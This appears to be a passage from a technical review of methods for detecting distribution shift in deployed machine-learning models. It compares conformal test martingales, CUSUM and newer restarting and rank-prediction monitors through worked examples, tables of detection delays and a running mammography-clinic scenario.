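Since the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, A and C cancel on average, however bad the synthetic labels are. Bad labels make the estimate noisier but not biased. The full method multiplies A and C by a factor learned from past data, so it relies less on poor synthetic labels. It then uses the estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keeps their guarantee on false alarms.

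In one experiment, a classifier of small photographs received 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step, and the images gradually became noisier. The running error crossed the tolerance at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same test using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm, but they had designed it for adapting models and this classifier was fixed.

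Another experiment monitored a language model as its questions became harder at step 200. The running error crossed the tolerance 80 steps later, and the alarm came about 220 steps after that, at about step 500. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. It came sooner with better synthetic labels, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, compared with step 509 with a small model. The rate of false alarms stayed below its 15% target.

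The synthetic labels saved only about 30 to 40 steps out of several hundred. The larger benefit is a guarantee that holds however the labelling model behaves under the shift.

But the true labels must come from a representative sample. Biopsies would not provide one, because the clinic performs them only on women it has recalled. Radiologists could instead read a random sixteenth of the images, about 16 a week, if the clinic accepted their readings as the true labels. At that rate, the 160 steps between the crossing and the alarm in the photograph experiment would take ten weeks.

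### What people do after the alarm

Nguyen and colleagues see the main advantage of monitoring over automatic adaptation as letting hospitals choose how to respond. After an alarm, a hospital can retrain the model, examine its errors more closely, test a replacement silently alongside it, or adapt it after all. They suggest that hospitals log the alarms for regular review by the staff or committees already responsible for their models.

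People can also recognise causes that no update from unlabelled images would fix, such as a faulty detector or a change in treatment. Until someone repairs the model or takes it out of service, it keeps making the same errors. The repair can be quick when the problem is visible and the remedy is simple. Kelly and colleagues, for example, moved their mammography threshold after about two weeks of silent running. For a clinic that relies on a running average or a few labels a week, the alarm could easily take longer than the repair.

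## How noisy reference data and first examples mislead a monitor

Updating after an alarm, scaling updates to the evidence and calling in people all depend on a monitor, and a monitor is least reliable when it has little data. A reference set of a few hundred images and the first few images after a change are both noisy samples of the conditions they come from. Noise in either sample can hide a real change or cause a false alarm. In the Drift Detection Method, for example, a false alarm can follow when the model happens to make few errors at the start. Betting monitors have stronger guarantees, but they can also be wrong early on.

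### Ranking each score among all the earlier ones

The earlier example of a gambler betting on a new scanner worked only if the clinic knew the old median score exactly. In 2003 Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a method that needs no such knowledge, the conformal test martingale. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far and bets on the ranks. The rank is called a conformal p-value. In the definition that Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, gives, it amounts to this when no two scores are equal:

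u = (number of earlier scores on one side of the new one + θ)/(number of scores so far, including the new one)

The rank can count the scores either below or above the new one, as long as the choice stays the same. Here it counts the scores below, so a high score gets a high rank. θ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 so that the ranks aren't limited to evenly spaced values.

If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores so far. The ranks are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the scores' distribution. POEM's linear bet, 1 + e(u − 0.5), is therefore fair, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same limit under exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition that requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally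 likely.

A conformal test martingale tests whether the stream has changed since it began, not whether it resembles the model's training data. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales on a harmful shift that was present from the first example. The martingales' wealth did not grow, because the shifted examples all resembled one another. A clinic that started such a monitor on the day it installed a new scanner, with no older images for comparison, would have the same problem. Detection improved when some unshifted examples came first, but the martingales still detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

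### When shifted examples join the reference set

Even if a monitor starts with older images, it adds every new score to the set it compares later scores with. After a change, this set fills up with shifted scores, so further shifted scores begin to look normal, a problem called test-time contamination.

Suppose a monitor starts with four reference scores, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a new scanner then produces scores around 60. The table gives each new score's rank as the share of comparison scores below it, leaving out θ for simplicity.

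| New score | Rank among the four reference scores | Rank among all earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 58 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 61 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 59 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The score of 57 is far above every score from the old scanner, yet it ranks near the middle because the set already contains three scores from the new scanner. With e = 1, six bets on the ranks in the last column raise the wealth to 5.0, compared with 11.4 for the fixed set. After 36 scores from the new scanner, the next one has an average rank of only 0.55.

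Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) showed this on a longer stream in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They started with 100 reference scores from a standard bell curve, added 300 more from the same curve, and then shifted the curve up by one standard deviation for 2,000 examples. The ranks jumped at the change and then sank back towards 0.5. The average rank should be about 0.76 just after such a change and about 0.54 at the end.

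Contamination also limits how much evidence the monitor can collect. If a shift initially moves the average rank away from 0.5 by a small amount d, the best straight-line bet at first adds about 6d² per example to the natural logarithm of the wealth. As m shifted examples join the N clean ones in the set, the difference shrinks to about dN/(N + m), so the total gain over an endless stream is only about 6d²N. If a shift moves the average rank to 0.6 when the set holds 50 clean examples, the total is 3 and the wealth typically levels off near 20, too little for an alarm at the 1% level. Changes soon after deployment are therefore the hardest to detect, because the set holds few clean examples by then.

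Contamination matters much less when there are plenty of clean examples. Vovk simulated 10,000 zeros and ones, with the share of ones rising from 10% to 40% halfway through. He notes that the new share gradually becomes "the new normal", which slows the growth of the evidence. Still, a martingale designed for that exact change reached a median wealth of about 10²⁶⁹, and a general-purpose one also produced decisive evidence.

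### A fixed reference set has a bias of its own

One remedy is to compare every new score with the original reference set and never add to that set, but the monitor then accumulates evidence of a shift even when nothing has changed. In the demonstration by Shaer and colleagues, using a fixed set kept the ranks high for all 2,000 shifted examples.

Suppose the reference scores happen to be slightly low. New scores from the same scanner then rank slightly high on average for as long as the monitor runs. The gambler learns to bet on high ranks and makes a steady profit. The ranks are no longer independent, because the same chance error in the reference set affects them all.

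For n reference scores, the average rank of new scores differs from 0.5 by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.29/√n. That is 0.029 for 100 scores and 0.009 for 1,000. With an error of that size, the best bet adds about 1/(2n) per example to the logarithm of the wealth, so the wealth reaches 1/α after roughly

2n × ln(1/α)

examples. At the 1% level, this is about 920 examples for a reference set of 100 and 9,200 for a set of 1,000. The mammography clinic would have a false alarm after about four weeks with the smaller set and 37 weeks with the larger one. Learning the bet would take the gambler some extra time, but the bias never goes away.

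Shaer and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations without any shift. A monitor that simply used a fixed reference set exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit even when the set was large, and exceeded it most when the set was small. POEM also uses a fixed set, but with about 12,500 images, the bias is very small.

### Charging each bet for the uncertainty

The repair that Shaer and colleagues propose is to work out how wrong the reference set could be and charge the gambler for it. They draw a confidence band around the reference distribution. For any score x, the reference set gives an estimate of the share of old scores at or below x, and with probability 1 − δ the true share is within w of that estimate for every x at once. The simplest band has the same width everywhere:

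w = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and w is 0.136 for 100 reference examples and 0.043 for 1,000. Each new example then multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ × (e(u − 0.5) − |e|w), where κ = 1/(0.5 + w)

The term |e|w is the charge. It grows with the size of the bet and applies whether the bet wins or loses, while κ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2. If the band is correct, the gambler cannot gain more from the reference set's bias than the charge takes away, so the game is at best fair to the gambler.

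With 100 reference examples and e at 0.5, a rank of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.13. A rank of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.97, so the gambler loses money even though the score is above the middle of the old range. With 1,000 reference examples, the same two ranks multiply the wealth by 1.24 and 1.05.

The charge also hides real shifts. With 100 reference examples, the gambler makes no systematic profit while the average rank stays between 0.36 and 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, any shift smaller than about half a standard deviation stays within that range. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54, which hides shifts smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many examples, so narrowing it to between 0.49 and 0.51 would take about 18,400, or 74 weeks of the clinic's images.

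A larger reference set also speeds up the detection of shifts outside the hidden range. Let Δ be the amount by which the average rank's distance from 0.5 exceeds w. Shaer and colleagues prove that, for a shift present from the first example, the expected delay is at most a multiple of

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(αΔ)) + 1/Δ²

A shift of one standard deviation has a Δ of about 0.12 with 100 reference examples and 0.22 with 1,000, so the factor 1/Δ² is about three times as large with the smaller set. According to Shaer and colleagues, earlier conformal test martingales had no such limit on their detection delay and no guarantee of eventually detecting a shift.

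### How well the guarantee holds

If the band is correct, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. But the band can be wrong for up to a fraction δ of reference sets, and nothing limits false alarms for those. The overall chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α + (1 − α)δ. In their simulations of shifts, Shaer and colleagues set α at 5% and δ at 10%, so the overall limit is 14.5%. An operator who wants an overall limit of 5% has to split that 5% between α and δ.

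Measured rates have been much better than this. Shaer and colleagues found no rate above 5% in 100 simulated runs at each reference size. Kuang and Xia repeated the check in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), using reference sets of 10 to 5,000 examples and 10,000 runs of 20,000 examples each, and again found no rate above 5%.

However, they also found a case in which the method fails completely. When scores were either 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1,000 reference examples and no shift, the monitor raised a false alarm within 200 examples in all 5,000 runs. The method counts tied reference scores as if they were lower, so half of the new scores ranked 1.0 and the other half about 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The band does not allow for this error. Breaking ties at random removes the problem. This matters for any classifier that rounds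 its scores to a few values.

### Delays with large and small reference sets

Shaer and colleagues compared their monitor with the standard one, whose reference set grows. With 1,000 reference scores from a bell curve, theirs detected immediate, delayed and gradual shifts faster. They also used the prediction entropy of a vision transformer to detect the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, with 100, 500 or 4,000 clean images for reference. Their monitor was faster with 500 or more. With 100, it sometimes missed digital corruptions such as compression, which change the entropy least. Nine of its 150 runs reached the end of the 37,500-image stream without an alarm, compared with four for the standard monitor. With so few reference images, allowing for uncertainty did more harm than letting shifted data into the reference set.

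Kuang and Xia avoid the charge by predicting the ranks exactly. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Before any new scores arrive, each gap is equally likely to receive the next one. Once a score lands in a gap, that gap is probably wider than average, so it becomes a likelier place for later scores. If nothing has changed, the probability that new score number t lands in gap j is

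(1 + number of earlier new scores in gap j)/(n + t)

The gambler bets on how the actual rank will differ from this prediction. An accidental bias in the reference set gradually becomes part of the prediction, so the gambler can't keep profiting from it. The overall chance of a false alarm is at most α, and no band is needed.

Kuang and Xia reran the bell-curve tests with 1,000 reference scores and a 5% false-alarm limit. The table shows how many examples each monitor needed after the start of the shift to detect it in 80% of runs. Shift sizes are in standard deviations.

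| Shift | Kuang and Xia | Shaer and colleagues | Growing reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | 24 | 30 | 37 |
| 1.5, immediate | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| 2, immediate | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 2, after about 200 unchanged examples | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| 0.015 more per example | 68 | 77 | 76 |
| 0.05 more per example | 33 | 37 | 40 |

The differences are modest with 1,000 reference scores but very large with a few dozen. In another test, Kuang and Xia monitored a classifier's entropy on heavily corrupted small photographs. The next table shows how many images each monitor needed to reach an 80% detection rate.

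| Reference images | Kuang and Xia | Shaer and colleagues | Growing reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | more than 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

With 20 reference images, w is 0.30, so the gambler in the Shaer method can profit only if a shift pushes the average rank above 0.80 or below 0.20. A monitor can therefore be useful very early if the shift is large and the method doesn't waste its few reference examples.

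Exact prediction has a drawback similar to contamination. Suppose the first six new scores are all higher than the four reference scores, as in the scanner example. The formula then gives a probability of 7/11, or 64%, that the seventh will be too, so another high score would not be very surprising. If a shift is present from the start, the expected signal fades in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t) and has halved once there are about as many new examples as reference examples.

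No method can fully overcome a small reference set. An endless stream of new images reveals the new conditions perfectly but adds nothing to what the monitor knows about the old ones. Kuang and Xia prove that if a bell curve moves by μ standard deviations, any monitor that keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution will detect the move with probability at most

Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645)

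where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 reference examples and a move of half a standard deviation, the probability is at most 47%, however long the monitor runs.

A larger reference set doesn't help if the monitor measures the wrong thing. When Kuang and Xia widened the bell curve by half without moving its centre, monitors that bet on the average rank, as POEM does, almost never detected the change within 1,000 examples. A bet on how far ranks lie from the middle detected it in nearly every run. Dividing the starting wealth equally between the two kinds of bet covers changes in both centre and width, and the monitor always has at least half the wealth it would have had from the better bet alone. For the immediate one-standard-deviation shift, dividing the wealth raised the detection delay from 24 examples to 27.

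### Warm-up periods and thresholds on small bets

The gambler's first bets are also noisy. In Shaer and colleagues' published algorithm, the bet starts at zero and can range from −0.5 to 0.5. With 1,000 reference examples, any first rank below 0.43 or above 0.57 moves the bet straight to one of these limits. If nothing has changed, this happens about six times out of seven. Suppose the first rank is 0.6 and the second is 0.3. The bet goes to 0.5 after the first rank, loses 22% of the wealth on the second, and then moves to −0.5.

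A warm-up period avoids these losses. In their ImageNet-C tests, Shaer and colleagues let the monitor learn from the first 50 examples without betting. After that, the learning rule takes much smaller steps. They say the warm-up steadies the method and reduces premature alarms. The guarantee on false alarms holds without a warm-up, because it already covers the first bets. Unlike in the warm-up, the monitor does bet during POEM's action delay.

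The warm-up slows detection when the shift begins before or during it. If the scanner changed just before the monitor started, the first 50 images would add nothing to the wealth, and no alarm could come before the 51st. The monitor could at least use those images to choose which way to bet. A monitor that also added them to its reference set would do worse. If it started with 100 clean images, it would lose a third of its signal before its first bet, because 50 of its 150 reference images would come from the changed scanner.

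Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured both sides of this trade-off on ImageNet-C. When the images were corrupted from the start, the older monitors detected the shift later than a new one that bets from the first image, mostly because of their 50-image warm-up. With 1,000 reference images, the older monitors were faster only when the corruption began after 125 clean images, because the warm-up had saved them from early losses.

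Losses continue after the warm-up because the learned bet keeps fluctuating around zero and a deduction for uncertainty is applied to every bet. With 1,000 reference examples and a 95% band, a constant bet of 0.1 would typically cut the wealth to about a tenth over 250 unchanged examples, or one week at the clinic.

Shaer and colleagues therefore set any bet smaller than a threshold to zero. They tested several thresholds on an immediate shift and on one that came after 200 unchanged examples. Without a threshold, the gambler's wealth gradually shrank and detection suffered. A threshold of 0.2 also slowed detection, because the gambler won nothing from the early part of the shift, before the bet reached the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 worked best in both cases, though they used 0.05 for ImageNet-C.

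An operator cannot tune these settings in the same way, because the best values depend on when the shift will come. Liu and colleagues remove both settings with a monitor that divides the starting dollar among gamblers who begin betting at different times, holding each gambler's share in cash until then. On bell-curve scores that had shifted from the start, their monitor detected the shift about as fast as the older methods did, and its main advantage comes when a shift follows a long quiet period.

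### Abnormal examples in the reference set

Besides being small or biased by chance, a reference set may contain examples that do not belong there, such as images from a week when a detector was faulty. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection Under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied this problem for tests that judge whether a single new example is abnormal. They prove that, under realistic conditions where nobody has tampered with the data, a few abnormal reference examples push the false alarm rate below the stated rate. However, the test also detects fewer abnormal examples.

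Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference images are abnormal and score higher than all the normal ones. A test at the 1% level flags a new image only if it scores among the top 10 or so. A new abnormal image therefore has to outscore about 40 of the 50 abnormal images in the reference set, which happens only about a fifth of the time. With a clean reference set, the test would flag every new abnormal image.

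A monitor that bets in both directions, however, can raise false alarms when the reference data is noisy. If a share c of the reference scores comes from a bell curve one standard deviation too high, the average rank of normal new scores falls from 0.5 to about 0.5 − 0.26c. With 1,000 reference examples, the band of 0.043 covers this error until c reaches about one sixth. Beyond that, betting on low ranks can be profitable, and the monitor will eventually raise an alarm about normal images.

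Bashari and colleagues clean the reference set with a small number of labels. They use a model to pick out the most suspicious reference examples, have people check as many as the budget allows, and remove only those confirmed as abnormal. In their experiments on real data, this improved detection without raising false alarms above the stated rate. Removing every suspicious example without checking would be riskier, because some would be unusual but normal, and similar examples would later look abnormal.

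## How many examples a reliable alarm needs

Better bets and larger reference sets shorten the delay, but only down to a limit that depends on how much the new examples differ from the old ones and on how rare false alarms have to be. Statisticians worked out this limit between the 1950s and the 1980s for the case where both distributions are known exactly. Deployed monitors never have that much information, but the limit is a benchmark for them.

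### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. Let p(x) be the probability density of a score x under the old conditions and q(x) its density under the new ones. The log-likelihood ratio ln(q(x)/p(x)) is positive when the new conditions explain the score better. CUSUM adds up these ratios, returns to zero whenever the total would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

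Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)))

In this example, scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the old mean. A new scanner raises the mean by one standard deviation, so the log-likelihood ratio for a score x is x − 0.5. The table shows CUSUM applied to nine scores, the last five from the new scanner.

| Example | Scanner | Score x | x − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
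| 1 | old | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | old | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | old | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | old | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | new | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | new | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | new | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | new | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| 9 | new | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at the ninth example, the fifth from the new scanner. Without the resets, the total would have been −2.0 when the scanner changed and only 1.5 at the ninth example. The resets keep a quiet period from offsetting later evidence, and they help more when the quiet period is longer.

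A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ examples before a false alarm. A threshold of 3 therefore guarantees only about 20. To guarantee an average of 10,000 examples, which is 40 weeks at the mammography clinic, h has to be ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

### The shortest possible delay

After a change, S rises on average by the mean log-likelihood ratio of the new examples. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one:

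KL = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If each new example adds KL on average, climbing to a threshold of ln γ takes about

ln γ / KL

examples, where γ is the mean time to a false alarm. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do better than this to a first approximation, which becomes exact as false alarms become very rare. The result concerns the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment. For CUSUM, that is when S is at zero. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal: no detector with the same mean time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. As Liu and colleagues note, both results are for independent examples from two known distributions.

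If a bell curve shifts by μ standard deviations, KL is μ²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 examples, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 9.2/0.5 = 18 examples to detect, and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 9.2/0.02 = 460. The clinic would collect 18 images in less than a day and 460 in just under two weeks.

The formula overestimates the delay for faint shifts. With such shifts, each example moves S only slightly, so a threshold of 9.2 produces far fewer false alarms than one per 10,000 examples, and the operator can lower it. Setting the threshold to allow one false alarm per 10,000 examples reduces the average delays to about 15 and 220 examples, according to a standard approximation for CUSUM.

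The delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the strictness of the alarm. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/KL examples, which is about 5 for the larger shift here and 115 for the smaller one.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, while a test martingale controls the chance of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no monitor can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a less than 100% chance of ever raising one. This is because any chance that a false alarm never comes makes the average time infinite.

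Over ten years, the clinic would see 130,000 images. If nothing changed, a monitor that averages one false alarm per 10,000 images would raise about 13 false alarms in that time, while a monitor with a 5% lifetime guarantee would have at most a 5% chance of raising any.

A detector with a long average time to a false alarm can also raise many of its false alarms early. One that raised an alarm at the first image half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 images, would average about 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also limit early false alarms. In their version of average-time control, the chance of a false alarm within the first m examples is at most m/γ. With γ at 10,000, that chance is at most 2.5% in the clinic's first week. They recommend the lifetime guarantee where a false alarm would do unacceptable harm, and the average-time guarantee where an occasional one is tolerable.

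### Why a lifetime guarantee makes late changes slower to detect

CUSUM has the same worst-case delay whether the change comes in the first week or the tenth year. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay of a monitor with a lifetime guarantee must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even when both distributions are known.

Their proof divides the examples from number t to number 2t into windows of d examples each, which makes t/d windows. If nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm in all these windows together is at most α. At least one window must therefore have a chance of αd/t or less. Let the change come just before that window. If the monitor usually detects changes within d examples, it now has to raise an alarm in this window with substantial probability. The only difference from an unchanged stream is the d new examples, which carry d × KL of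 evidence on average. Making such an improbable alarm likely takes about ln(t/(αd)) of evidence, so for large t the delay must be at least of the order of

ln(t/α) / KL

The proof loses a factor of about four. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas avoid this loss by defining the delay as the number of examples within which a monitor detects the change with a chosen probability. For any monitor with a lifetime guarantee, this delay is at least ln t/KL for late changes, to a first approximation.

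After a year without a change at the clinic, t is 13,000. With a 5% lifetime guarantee, the formula ln(t/α)/KL gives about 25 examples for a shift of one standard deviation and 620 for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. After ten years without a change, instead of one, these numbers would be higher by about 5 and 115. That growth is slow enough to be acceptable for a clinic, provided its monitor comes close to the limit.

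### Restarting the bets

Many monitors are far slower than this because their gamblers lose money during a quiet period and have to win it back. Liu and colleagues prove that if a gambler places the same bet from the first day, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period, as it does with a running average of errors. With 1,000 reference examples and a 95% band, allowing for uncertainty about the reference set makes the gambler lose about a fifth as much on each quiet example as it wins on each example after a one-standard-deviation shift. After 4,000 quiet examples, the gambler needs about 800 examples from after the shift to break even.

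CUSUM avoids this by giving every new gambler a fresh dollar, at the cost of the lifetime guarantee. The monitor from Liu and colleagues keeps the guarantee by dividing a single dollar, with the share

πₛ = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

going to the one who starts at example s. These shares add up to exactly one dollar and shrink about as slowly as they can while still doing so. The first gambler gets 37 cents. The one who starts after 1,000 quiet examples gets about 0.0000145 dollars and has to multiply that by 1.4 million to bring the monitor to 20 dollars, the threshold for a 5% guarantee. After 8,000 quiet examples, the factor is about 19 million. These factors look forbidding, but wealth grows exponentially, and their logarithms are 14.1 and 16.7. A quiet period eight times as long therefore requires only 2.6 more units of log wealth.

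Each gambler uses a universal portfolio, which spreads the stake over every possible fixed bet and lets the successful ones grow. After n examples, its log wealth is at most ln(2n + 1) below that of the best fixed bet. For 50 examples, that limit is about 4.6.

On bell-curve scores that shifted by one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference examples, the median delay was 22 examples for an immediate change and 54 for a change after 4,000 quiet examples. For the older monitor from Shaer and colleagues, the median delay rose from 24 to 216. That monitor had lost little money by the time of the change, because it sets small bets to zero. Its delay came mostly from learning, since its bet moved away from zero only slowly after so many quiet examples.

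The restarting monitor had a smaller advantage when the change was gradual. When the mean rose by 0.015 standard deviations per example after 4,000 examples without a shift, it took 88 examples to raise an alarm, and the older monitor took 179.

Liu and colleagues also ran the monitors on the prediction entropy of a vision transformer, with 8,000 clean images before the ImageNet-C corruptions began. The table gives the median number of corrupted images before an alarm.

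| Reference images | Restarting bets | Shaer and colleagues | Growing reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 388 | 251 |
| 250 | 72 | 296 | 272 |
| 500 | 62 | 264 | 261 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |
| 4,000 | 44 | 229 | 229 |

With 1,000 reference images, the restarting monitor detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the other two detected none that quickly. A gambler who knew when the corruption would begin and which fixed bet would do best needed only 8 images, so most of the remaining delay comes from not knowing these two things.

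The restarting monitor has a weakness with small reference sets that the medians don't show. With 100 reference images, it failed to detect 8% of the changes within 2,000 corrupted images, while the monitor with a growing reference set detected them all. On digital corruptions such as compression, the restarting monitor's median delay was 1,065 images, against 384 for the growing set. The restarting monitor still has to allow for uncertainty about its 100 images, while the growing set had added 8,000 clean ones. A clinic with few reference images and a long period without changes might do better with a growing set.

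The proven limit on the restarting monitor's delay is much looser than these results. It shows how the delay grows, but the actual length has to be measured in experiments. For the one-standard-deviation shift after 4,000 quiet examples, the limit is about 16,000 examples, while the measured delay was 54.

Restarting at every example also takes more computation as the stream gets longer. Liu and colleagues used a fast algorithm to process 12,000 examples in 43 seconds, but it needed 7.8 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 examples, or 80 weeks of data from the clinic.

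### When the monitor knows neither distribution

Two papers from September 2026 study how short the delay can be when neither the old distribution nor the new one is known. Like a standard conformal test martingale, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's monitor ranks each score among all the earlier ones, without a separate reference set.

They first prove how slow the standard method can be. In one example, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and somewhat higher after it, and the gambler uses the bet that would be ideal for the new scores if the old distribution were known. The gambler loses about 0.041 units of log wealth per quiet example and gains at most 0.459 on each example after the change. The delay is therefore almost always at least 9% of the quiet period, or 900 examples after 10,000 quiet ones. Building CUSUM from a conformal martingale in the usual way does not solve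 the problem, and the delay can grow with √γ instead of ln γ. Spreading the money over several bets does not help either if they all start at the beginning.

Their solution is again to restart the bets at every example. If the gamblers' starting amounts add up to one dollar, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If every gambler starts with a full dollar, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay approaches ln T/KL in the first case, where T is the number of examples before the change, and ln γ/KL in the second. These match the limits for monitors that know both distributions, so to a first approximation, not knowing the distributions eventually adds no delay.

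The result depends on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and the distribution changes once, abruptly.
- KL is positive and finite.
- The change comes ever later, so that T grows without limit. For the average-time version, T must also be much larger than ln γ, and much smaller than γ if false alarms before the change are to be negligible.
- The score keeps all the information in the input. Otherwise the divergence between the scores replaces the divergence between the inputs, and it is usually smaller, so detection takes longer.

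The change has to come late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if T is fixed, no monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit of α can reliably detect every possible change. For some changes, the monitor's chance of ever raising an alarm is hardly above α. As with Kuang and Xia's limit on small reference sets, the cause is that waiting longer doesn't add to the few old examples.

The optimal method also has to learn what the change looks like. It divides the stream into short blocks, makes a histogram of the ranks in each block, and uses it to reorder the ranks in the next one, so that ranks that have become more common count as high. With the published settings, however, this step has no effect on any real stream. After a year at the clinic, each block would hold four images. The histogram has only one bin, which leaves the order unchanged, until the stream length T or the mean time to a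 false alarm γ reaches about 10¹¹¹ examples.

The simulations in the paper support restarting, but they do not test whether a monitor can learn an unknown change without performing worse. They use a fixed score and a single fixed bet on a bell curve that moves by 1.2 standard deviations. For the changes that came latest, restarting shortened the median delay by a factor of about 350. The older method's true delays may have been even longer than measured, because Bhattacharyya and Ramdas stopped each run at six times the length of the quiet period.

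Kuang and Xia start from a fixed reference set and place no restriction on the new distribution except that it must shift the feature the gambler bets on, such as the average rank. Let Δ be the size of that shift and ν the number of quiet examples. With high probability, the delay is at most a multiple of

r + √(νr), where r is about (1/Δ²) × ln(ν/(αΔ))

The delay can therefore grow with the square root of the quiet period, much faster than with its logarithm. But the result holds for a change at any time and does not require an infinitely long quiet period. It does require a large enough reference set, which the constants in the proof formally put at more than a million examples.

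Experiments with far smaller reference sets follow the predicted trend. Kuang and Xia tested a two-standard-deviation shift with 1,000 reference examples, as did Liu and colleagues. Kuang and Xia report how many examples it took to detect 80% of changes, while Liu and colleagues report the median number. Because these measures differ, the table gives both teams' results for the monitor from Shaer and colleagues.

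| Quiet examples | Kuang and Xia (80%) | Shaer and colleagues (80%) | Liu and colleagues (median) | Shaer and colleagues (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27 | 34 | 23 | 24 |
| 600 | 43 | 55 | 26 | 43 |
| 4,000 | 113 | 147 | 30 | 122 |

When the number of quiet examples rose from 600 to 4,000, the delay of Kuang and Xia's monitor grew by a factor of 2.6, which matches the square root of 4,000/600. The restarting monitor's delay hardly grew. With 4,000 quiet examples, the restarting monitor's delay was 75% shorter than the Shaer monitor's, and Kuang and Xia's was 23% shorter.

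Kuang and Xia's monitor has the stronger guarantee. It limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, while the limit for the restarting monitor, which uses the same reference band as the Shaer monitor, is 14.5%. In practice, the restarting monitor raised a false alarm before the shift in only 0.2% of runs. The two improvements could in principle be combined, because predicting the ranks exactly removes the need to allow for uncertainty, and restarting keeps the quiet period before the shift from delaying the alarm.

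### Learning the change from a small sample

CUSUM can fail when the actual shift differs from the one it was designed for. The ratio x − 0.5 is designed for a shift of one standard deviation, so a shift of only 0.4 standard deviations makes the average step −0.1. S then keeps falling back to zero and triggers the alarm only by chance. When the new distribution is unknown, the monitor has to estimate it from the same few examples that serve as evidence of the shift.

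Several methods from before 2025 use a classifier to detect shift. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) trains one during deployment to tell reference examples from new ones. The classifier guesses where each example came from before it is trained on the answer. If nothing has changed, its guesses are right half the time in the long run, so accuracy reliably above 50% is evidence of a shift.

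A test that counts only a classifier's right and wrong guesses wastes information. When a bell curve has moved by one standard deviation, even the best classifier is right 69% of the time, and each guess provides about 0.075 units of evidence. Reaching the 9.2 units that CUSUM needs for one false alarm per 10,000 takes about 122 guesses. If half of those concern new images, the test needs 61 new images, compared with 18 for CUSUM. For a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the best accuracy is 54%, and the test needs about 1,450 new images, compared with 460 for CUSUM. Training the classifier takes additional time.

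*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to tell recent examples from older ones in the same stream. The method is designed for robots with high-dimensional inputs such as camera images, and the paper reports that it detects shift up to 11 times faster than earlier methods.

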